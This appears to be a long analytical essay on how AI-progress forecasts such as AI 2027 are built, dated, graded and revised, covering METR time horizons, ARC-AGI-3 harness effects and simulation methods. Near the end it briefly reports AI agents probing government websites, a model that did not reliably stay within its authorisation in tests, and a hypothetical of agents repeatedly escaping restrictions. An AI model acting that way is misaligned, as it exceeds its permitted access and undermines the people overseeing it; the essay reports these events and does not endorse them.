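A late breakthrough can have a bigger effect than an early one, because companies will have more computing power ready for it. Suppose a new method starts to work at 10²⁷ FLOP. If someone invents it when the largest training runs are that size, companies can scale it up only as fast as the supply of chips grows. At the recent growth in physical computation of four to five times a year, a hundredfold increase would take about three years. If the largest runs have already reached 10²⁹ FLOP when someone invents the method, a company can use a hundred times the minimum almost at once.

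Companies may already have been using the chips, but for something less effective. The expansion of reinforcement learning after 2024 is an example. If a company raised reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 50% (invented figures), the method would get 50 times as much compute without any extra chips. That share could not grow 50-fold again, which is why Kokotajlo suspected that the faster trend since 2024 might be temporary.

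Nuclear weapons fit this pattern too. According to Grace, by the time physicists understood that they were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale, and the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The jump might have been smaller if people had known about the method for decades and developed it gradually. AI companies constantly try out new methods, so a large unused stock is less likely, unless a method works only at a scale that nobody tests.

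### Release dates and test set-ups

Some jumps appear in the data without any change in the pace of progress. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and companies release each model nine months after finishing it. If they cut the delay to three months, the public record gains an extra six months of progress, or 7.5 points, and then returns to its old slope. A company that withholds a strong model for a year produces a flat stretch followed by a step. According to the website Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR's estimate of the company's benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's published one mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

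The test itself can also change. ARC-AGI-3, published by the non-profit ARC Prize in March 2026, is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so an AI has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize scores each AI by how few actions it needs compared with people. The best model in ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark scored 0.5%. The record was 30.2% by late July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

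GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores for each level of reasoning.

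| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory preserved, the model did about equally well however much it reasoned. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology site TNW, notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the second harness beat its own best result in the first by 34 points. TNW also admits that it, like other outlets, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

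OpenAI had discovered the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game from scratch on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

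This experiment helps separate the model's progress from the change of harness. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. The gain was probably at least as large with memory preserved. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, where it had also done better in the official harness. It would probably have scored lower on the hidden games, which Astra almost completed. OpenAI's July set-up may differ in detail from the Provider Adapter, but a better harness alone cannot account for Astra's result.

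A threshold probably made the rise steeper. Once a leading model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected it to keep needing many more actions. A small improvement in working out rules could therefore turn a score near zero into a nearly perfect one. Software built around a model could have a similar effect. Tycho, a system listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can build and test a working model of each game before planning its moves. It scored 100% on the public games in July, more than a month before Astra, though its developers could study those games in advance.

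### From one test to general ability

ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. Still, a model that can learn them without instructions has gained an ability that a better score on memorised facts would not show. The result is good evidence that AI can now explore an unfamiliar system and work out its rules, at least when the system is small and responds predictably.

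The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is much weaker evidence about the rest of a researcher's or engineer's job. Over nearly the same months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company tracked. That is rapid progress, but much less than the rise on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where OpenAI's models had started even lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.4%. A forecaster who treated the ARC-AGI-3 scores as a measure of general ability would have expected agents to succeed at almost all of the research tasks.

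It is also a mistake to dismiss every jump as an artefact. If a milestone requires several abilities, its date depends on the last one to arrive, and a jump in that ability could bring the milestone forward by years even if an average of many benchmarks barely moved. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring several indicators in real time, using methods that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. For a case like ARC-AGI-3, the most useful check, and one of the cheapest, is to rerun the older models in the new harness on the same hidden games before redrawing the trend.

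## From a range of dates to a single year

In December 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. A story needs a single date for each event, so its writers have to choose one from the range. Before that, forecasters use a simulation to turn uncertain inputs into a range of dates, combine methods and adjust the result by judgement. Each of these steps can move the date by years.

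### How a simulation produces a lopsided range

The *AI 2027* simulation drew its uncertain inputs from lognormal distributions, as titotal explains. A lognormal quantity is as likely to fall below half its median as above double it. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the time horizon's doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, which gives a median of about 4.7 months.

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 25 months at the fast end of that interval, 47 at the median and 90 at the slow end. The fast end is therefore 22 months earlier than the median, and the slow end is 43 months later. The most likely arrival time, the mode, is around month 37, ten months before the median. This gap comes from uncertainty about the growth rate alone, since the calculation doesn't include wars, chip shortages or new laws.

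A simulation includes only the uncertainty that forecasters put into it. Lifland and Jurkovic started every run from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's chart showed wide error bars. titotal thought the published ranges severely understated the uncertainty, and later work by Lifland and Jurkovic's group supports this. The group's December 2025 model gave only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before the median date of the older time-horizon model. AI Futures Project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

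The late end of the range has even weaker support. The project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's series starts with an AI model from 2019, so in late 2025 the rule supported extending the trend to about 2032, which is also Lifland's median. The simulations run past 2050, although the project accepts that its forecasting model becomes less reliable the further it goes. Lifland's 2085 is best read as a sign that he doesn't know how late the milestone could be.

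### Weighting the methods

Forecasters can allow for mistakes in any one model by using several. In August 2026, each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave weights to three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, with the most weight on uplift. The project's model then combined the results into a weighted mixture. In an invented example, if the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the methods give an 80%, 60% and 20% chance of the milestone by 2030, the mixture gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 62%.

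The weights matter most when the methods disagree. To show how much the methods can disagree, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, without endorsing any of them.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement (250 hours) | Reaches Lifland's requirement (ten work years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
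| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradually accelerating ("quadexp") | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off | Never | Never |

If all six curves get equal weight, the chance that AI has met Lifland's requirement reaches 50% in mid-2029. A forecaster who uses the same METR data but rejects the two fastest curves and weights the other four equally gets mid-2031. The chance that AI never meets the requirement rises from 17% to 25%.

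### Adjustment by judgement

Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He made the same kind of adjustment in August 2026.

He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when his overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate and is glad he made the adjustment. This modestly supports adjusting a model's forecast by judgement, because his evidence is a later model and no AI had yet reached the milestone.

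For TED-AI, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction, putting his median at January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that he expected a faster takeoff than the model projected. The two adjustments together cut the gap between the medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI from more than five years to two and a half.

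Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. Intuitively, he expected the Automated Coder within five years, which conflicted with the model. He thought this intuition was probably wrong but still gave it some weight. He put the chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 at about 9%, and the chance of no AGI by 2050 at 6%.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead adjusted individual simulation runs to allow for automated chip development. He gave each run a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. This keeps each run a consistent sequence of events, whereas moving two medians separately can leave the time between them unexplained.

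An adjustment is hard to evaluate if the forecaster reports only the result. In 2025, titotal declined to discuss the overall forecasts in *AI 2027* because they came with no further explanation. By December, the project was publishing lists of the adjustments its forecasters had considered. Readers can now reject a particular reason for an adjustment, but they still can't check the adjustment's size, because a reason such as a possible data shortage doesn't establish whether to add six months or six years.

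### How the authors chose 2027

The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo, the lead author. It was his median forecast for AGI when the group started its first draft in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. He said the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him to make the change, though he suspected that a slowdown in gains from larger training runs had already shaped his intuitions. The draft was nearly complete by then, so the story kept its original year.

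| Median for AGI | First draft, January 2024 | Publication, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2038 | 2031 |

The project's history of its forecasts covers only these two authors, though Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, AI Futures Project described the authors' medians as "somewhat longer". That is fair for Kokotajlo's median but understates Lifland's, which was four years later than the date in the story.

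The philosopher Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that by the time of writing, 2027 had become more of an illustrative early scenario for Kokotajlo. This description fits the date of publication better than the months of drafting, because Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in January 2025.

Any detailed story may also give an earlier date than its author's median because it leaves out setbacks that are each unlikely. Suppose a milestone will take two years unless something goes wrong, and five independent setbacks, each with a 20% chance of happening, could each delay it by a year or more. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance that one particular setback happens and the other four don't is 8%. A story with no setbacks is therefore four times as likely as a story with only one particular setback, but its date is too early two times out of three. Lifland's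 reason for including some improbable events also applies to delays.

News coverage of the project's later forecasts also confused modes with medians. The project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other outlets had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with dates from its new model. Lifland's median for AGI had moved later by about three and a half years, to January 2035, but measuring from 2027 makes the delay look like seven or eight years.

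The project got those dates from the new model by setting every input to its median and running the model once. A date calculated this way can differ considerably from the median of many simulations, because the medians of several quantities generally don't add up to the median of their sum.

### When delays add up

Suppose a project has two independent stages, each of which takes one year with 60% probability and five years otherwise. The median for each stage is one year, so adding the medians gives two years.

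| Outcome | Probability | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages fast | 36% | 2 years |
| One fast, one slow | 48% | 6 years |
| Both slow | 16% | 10 years |

Six years is both the median total and the most likely one. A writer who chose the most likely length for each stage would therefore get a date that was neither the median nor the most likely one.

Real stages probably have less extreme ranges. Suppose each of two independent stages follows a lognormal distribution with a median of one year and an 80% interval from three months to four years. The median total is about two and a half years, only six months more than the sum of the medians. The gap also shrinks if the stages tend to be slow together. In the first example, if the stages were always either both fast or both slow, the total would be two years with 60% probability, so adding the medians would give the correct median total.

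If its inputs are right, a simulation totals the stage lengths correctly, because each run adds up one complete set of them. The median total can differ from the sum of the central estimates for each stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast is probably a small example, because its simulated median is about a year, while its central estimates add up to ten months.

*AI 2027* gives a range for the events of 2027 that is lopsided in the same way. In its scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything within that year. This pace was roughly the authors' median guess, and they thought progress could plausibly be five times faster or slower. If it were five times faster, it would take less than three months and finish in March 2027, nine months early. If it were five times slower, it would take until the end of 2031, four years late.

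### Chains of events

If a forecast has five independent stages, each with a 60% chance of being on time, the probability that all five are on time is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But the stages may not be independent. Lifland, for example, expects a fast takeoff to be more likely if companies automate coding early.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve. If it is easy, each stage has a 90% chance of being on time, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. Each stage still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all five are on time is now about 30%.

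The final date can also be right when some stages are not, because an early stage can make up for a late one. If each independent stage has a 60% chance of being on time, a 20% chance of being six months early and a 20% chance of being six months late, the last milestone arrives on time or early 64% of the time. This example assumes that early and late results are equally likely and equally large, so the lopsided delays described above would lower the chance. The 8% figure is therefore the chance that every stage is on time, and it can be a very poor estimate of the chance that the final date is right.

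Detail can make a forecast seem more likely to readers, even though each added detail is one more thing that could be wrong. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments in which people judged a specific event to be more likely than a general one that included it. In the best-known experiment, participants read about a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

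They found the same error among professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. Some analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were roughly three times as high on average, presumably because an invasion supplied a reason to suspend relations.

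The events in *AI 2027* explain one another in the same way. China's theft of a model explains why the race intensifies, and the race explains why OpenBrain's committee might ignore warnings. A reader who finds these connections convincing may come to think 2027 is more likely, even though each added event can only make the full story less likely.

The authors can reply that any specific future is improbable, including the one that will happen. Lifland put the chance that AI would have the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%, but the authors had to choose some goals. An unlikely plot also doesn't make the year less likely. Suppose the milestone has a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, and that if it does, events have a one in a thousand chance of following the plot. The plot then has a probability of 0.016%, but the milestone still has a 16% chance of arriving in 2027.

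The group considered many other plots in its role-playing exercises. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that the exercises start in the scenario's April 2027, when a superhuman coder already exists, because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most of the games end with superintelligence, though the AI doesn't always follow human intentions, and a few escalate to a world war. The outcomes depend on the rules and the players, so how often each one occurs doesn't measure how likely it is. The games still support the claim that the published plot is one illustration among many, at least for events after April 2027.

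This reply justifies the story's plot but not its date. A story can illustrate a wide range of futures and still give readers a poor idea of when to expect them. If its authors' median forecasts are one and four years later than the story's date, readers need to know that the date is on the early side.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. It had implied in earlier documents that its dates allowed for other kinds of slowdown, such as government intervention. But it said its members had not thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. It decided that a forecast with a clear condition would be more informative than a guess at how likely each possible slowdown was.

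This makes the new forecasts easier to interpret, but some of the earlier medians may not be comparable with them. To estimate when a milestone will actually arrive, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. The invented example below uses a 60% chance of no deliberate delay, a 25% chance of a one-year delay and a 15% chance of a four-year delay.

| By the end of | Chance at the fastest feasible pace | Chance with possible delays |
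|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 3% |
| 2027 | 25% | 16% |
| 2028 | 50% | 36% |
| 2029 | 65% | 52% |
| 2030 | 75% | 62% |

The median moves about a year later, even though there is probably no delay. The example also assumes that delays are equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. If companies and governments slow down in response to powerful AI, the earliest dates would move the most.

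Events in 2026 gave some support to that idea. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training again (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). Reuters then reported that it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

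A two-week pause has little direct effect on a forecast for 2028 or 2032. But it shows that a leading company will sometimes delay its strongest models, which gives a real example of why a conditional date can differ from an expected one.

A cancelled release affects some milestones more than others. The Automated Coder milestone depends on how useful AI is inside a company, so OpenAI could reach it with a model it never sells. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would probably take longer to agree that AGI existed if the public could not use it.

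The condition also leaves some cases unclear. If a company stops training because its agents keep escaping their restrictions, it has chosen to slow down, but it may also be unable to continue safely until its engineers build something better. One forecaster could call that a deliberate pause and exclude it from the forecast, while another could call it a technical obstacle that the forecast should have included.

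## How dated forecasts are scored and revised

Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 2%. If it arrives by then, the first forecaster gave that outcome 12.5 times as much probability as the second, which is strong evidence of better judgement. If it doesn't, the second gave that outcome 98% and the first 75%, a ratio of only 1.3. A missed date is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster who gave the milestone a 25% chance.

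Researchers would rather check calibration, which means checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. That takes many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. Until more forecasts resolve, people can check what a forecast implies for the years before the milestone, compare the pace of events with the pace described in a scenario, or run the forecaster's model on past data.

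### Predictions for the years in between

A forecast that gives only a final date can't be checked before then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines such a forecast. The post put the chance of Anthropic's prediction coming true at about 6%, but gave the company some credit for making one. To make the prediction testable, the post had to define the milestone more precisely and then work out what progress up to 2027 would have to look like.

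*AI 2027* supplied many of these numbers itself. It forecast that at the end of 2026, AI would be making software research 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year at a valuation of $2.5 trillion.

Time horizons are harder to use in this way, because two models can give the same final date but different paths to it. If AI progresses at the pace described in *AI 2027*, the original model puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project's newer model puts it at about a year, roughly 17 times as long. A horizon of 120 hours in December 2026 would therefore be on schedule under the original model but well behind schedule under the newer one.

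### The pace of *AI 2027*

The project's main test compares two clocks that both start when it published the story:

pace = time elapsed in the story ÷ time elapsed in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025. In the story, a leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. Progress that took two months in the story took six in reality, so the pace on this measure was about a third of the story's. Dividing the time left in the story by the pace gives the real time left, and therefore a date.

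AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The graders averaged predictions within categories such as revenue and computing power, then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

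In the story, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. That takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The graders preferred the lower figures because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a sensible reason, and it led them to the less flattering score. But the choice between 65% and 84% moves the start of the takeoff by seven months, even when everyone agrees on the facts. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved its own estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

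The choice of baseline can matter as much as the average. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central *AI 2027* trajectory in the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

### Hits and misses

In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. These are some of the predictions from both gradings.

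| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Automation of coding, early 2026 | Well under way | Close to the story |
| Chinese AI projects, mid-2026 | The state merges them and puts computing power first | No sign of it |
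| Security at the leading company, mid-2026 | Protected against criminal groups and insiders | Not secure against AI agents |

The descriptions of 2025 were more accurate than the numerical predictions. As predicted, AI agents that could order a meal or book a trip appeared but struggled to find users, while coding agents became much more useful. These predictions were also easier to get right, since some described things already happening in April 2025. The graders admit this was true of the passage on how companies train models.

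The August score is not directly comparable with the earlier one because the graders dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been far behind the forecast, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change in which predictions were graded.

The forecasters also thought about dropping their worst miss, a prediction of how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the project's members argued that AI had obviously become more prominent and that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. A reader trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who are interested in it. The argument that public attention doesn't affect AI progress is a good reason to drop the prediction,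 but it would have been more convincing before the result was known.

The oddest score was the 17% for research uplift. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mostly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting level. When it wrote *AI 2027*, it had not seen the METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It now puts uplift in late 2025 about where it had once put it in early 2025.

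Suppose (with invented numbers) that a story has uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.5x over a year. If uplift actually rose from 1.1x to 1.3x, it grew by the predicted amount but only reached the story's starting value, so the formula gives a pace of zero. The formula works well only if the story's starting value was accurate.

### Gradings from outside the project

The authors graded their own work, which required many judgements, such as which uplift estimate to believe. Independent checks are scarce. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around the start of October 2025, concluded that events were about a month behind the story's predictions for mid-2025. Losing one month in six is a pace of about 83%, well above the authors' own figure of 65% for the year. The authors therefore do not appear to have graded themselves generously, although the outside check covered a shorter period and fewer predictions.

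METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic led to a very different estimate of uplift, which three months earlier had been one of the measures lowering the average. METR reported a pace twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which had been published 19 months earlier. That is about 126% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted.

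METR is independent of the AI Futures Project, but outsiders can't check its figure. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. A sceptic of intelligence explosions complained that too much was missing, and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

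### Running a model on past data

Forecasters can also run a model of AI progress backwards to produce a backcast. The 50% time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, a difference of 11.7 doublings. At 4.5 months each, those doublings would take 53 months, which would put GPT-2 in late 2020, but OpenAI released it in 2019.

This failure doesn't show that 4.5 months is the wrong rate for the next few years, because progress may have sped up. A good backcast doesn't prove a forecast right either, since a forecaster can adjust a model until it fits the past. Backcasts are most useful for finding mistakes, because a curve that implies an impossible past probably contains one.

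titotal pointed out that the timelines model in *AI 2027* implied implausible values for both past time horizons and AI's past contribution to research. AI Futures Project found that a bug in the code was largely responsible. Fixing it greatly improved the backcasts of AI's contribution and of superexponential time horizons, but made the exponential curve fit worse. The project admits that the good fit was luck, because nobody had tried a backcast before publication. It also warns against relying too much on backcasts, since METR's early trend is noisy and combines three benchmarks with different properties.

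### What the code errors did to the date

The forecasters had estimated how much AI speeds up its own development now and how much it will when the superhuman coder arrives. The code was meant to fill in the values between these estimates on a logarithmic scale, but a bug made them too high. If the speedup is 1.1x now and 5x at the milestone (invented values), it should be √(1.1 × 5), or about 2.3x, halfway there. Because of the bug, AI sped up its own development too early in the simulation. Correcting this alone delayed the median forecast by nine months.

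Peter Johnson, another outside critic, found further problems. After the project addressed all the problems he and titotal had raised, plus a few smaller ones of its own, the time-horizon model's median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project paid each critic $500.

The project considers errors of this size normal in a young field and mentions Davidson's model, whose date moved ten years in the other direction after corrections. The comparison is fair, but it also supports titotal's complaint that the published ranges were too narrow. A simulation's random draws don't account for the chance that its code is wrong.

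### The parts of the five-year revision

The December 2025 model made a bigger change. With every input at its median, the superexponential version of the old model predicted the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted it in December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for various inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
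| Less help from AI before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

The two years in the second row come partly from adding diminishing returns to research, which were missing from the old model by accident, and partly from lower estimates of uplift along the way. About half of that reduction in uplift was also due to the interpolation bug.

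Only 0.6 years of the total delay clearly came from observing AI progress, because time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied. Even that figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success. Most of the delay would have appeared in April 2025 if the forecasters had built the better model then.

### How the medians moved

The next table lists the three milestones separately. The dates for the superhuman coder (SC) are model outputs based on Lifland's inputs. The dates for the other two are overall judgements, with Kokotajlo's median first and Lifland's second.

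| Forecast made | SC | Automated Coder | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | – | 2028 / 2031 |
| Mid-2025, with corrections | November 2029 | – | End of 2029 / 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 / 2035 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | About 2032 | Late 2029 / 2032 | December 2030 / January 2035 |
| April 2026 | – | Mid-2028 / mid-2030 | About mid-2029 / mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | – | 2027 or earlier (implied) | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

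The April 2026 update brought the dates forward again. AI Futures Project had added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's coding tool had also reached $2.5 billion in yearly revenue nine months after its release.

Kokotajlo's forecast changed by about a year and a half, partly because he lowered the time horizon he thought the milestone required. On an exponential trend, the lower requirement accounts for six to nine months of that change.

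The August update made the dates slightly earlier, although a reader of AI Futures Project noticed that Kokotajlo's chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23% and his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. In November, after METR's report, the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. It comes after the Automated Coder in the project's model, so the date in the last row is implied.

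The longer history in AI Futures Project shows that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI changed in very different ways. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. It then stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 for five years. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 by December 2024, then moved back to a later date in 2025.

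### Other forecasters' records

Lifland revised his forecast in 2022 after he and most other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

Three years later, forecasters overestimated progress on a benchmark instead. Survey respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Cotra, who had entered the same survey in December 2024, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The next year, she was too cautious about capabilities. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) adds that she had to reconsider her prediction that AI would not get a paper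 into a top mathematics journal, though the result was more ambiguous than she first thought.

A wrong benchmark forecast need not change a forecaster's date for a milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it notes that someone could expect rapid gains and still predict a late date for human-level AI because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. The author didn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much after overshooting.

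Superforecasters have almost no track record on distant AI milestones. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, their median date for an AI that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation test and learning an old Atari game, was 2060. The experts' median was 2046. Neither date can be scored yet, but the superforecasters' answers to other questions were hard to reconcile. They gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but in a survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound economic change. By 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that its newer panel had, within nine months, raised its expectations of the impact AI would have by 2040.

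Older predictions give little reason for confidence in experts. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of AI. They found that experts contradicted one another, and that the experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters most often put AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in.

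Kokotajlo's record doesn't follow that pattern, since his expected wait fell from about ten years in 2020 to about three in April 2025. He also wrote a story in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the story's accuracy and lists some misses. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, which it did in late 2022, and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which also happened in 2022. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. He was assessing a forecaster already known for a successful prediction, and there may be many others whose stories from 2021 nobody remembers.

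### What frequent revisions mean

Even a sound forecast may need to be revised. Someone who gives an event a 23% chance must eventually move to 0% or 100%, so some large revisions are unavoidable. But a good forecaster should not be able to predict their direction. If new evidence is equally likely to raise a 30% forecast to 50% or lower it to 10%, the average revised forecast is still 30%. A forecaster who expects that average to be 40% should forecast 40% today.

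Kokotajlo openly broke this rule in December 2025. He had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and wrote in AI Futures Project that he expected his next update to move in that direction, which it did. thezvi similarly argues that many of the reactions to METR's November report should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Waiting for METR was more defensible than thezvi allows, since AI companies have reasons to exaggerate, but a forecaster can give the companies' claims partial weight before anyone confirms them.

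Supporters of the project can point out that it revised its forecasts in both directions and published its reasons. Its later medians also stayed within the ranges it had given, such as Lifland's original 80% interval for the superhuman coder, which ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. A year of data should not always narrow the range. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project expected uncertainty to fall on average, but noted that it could grow if the milestone began to look further away.

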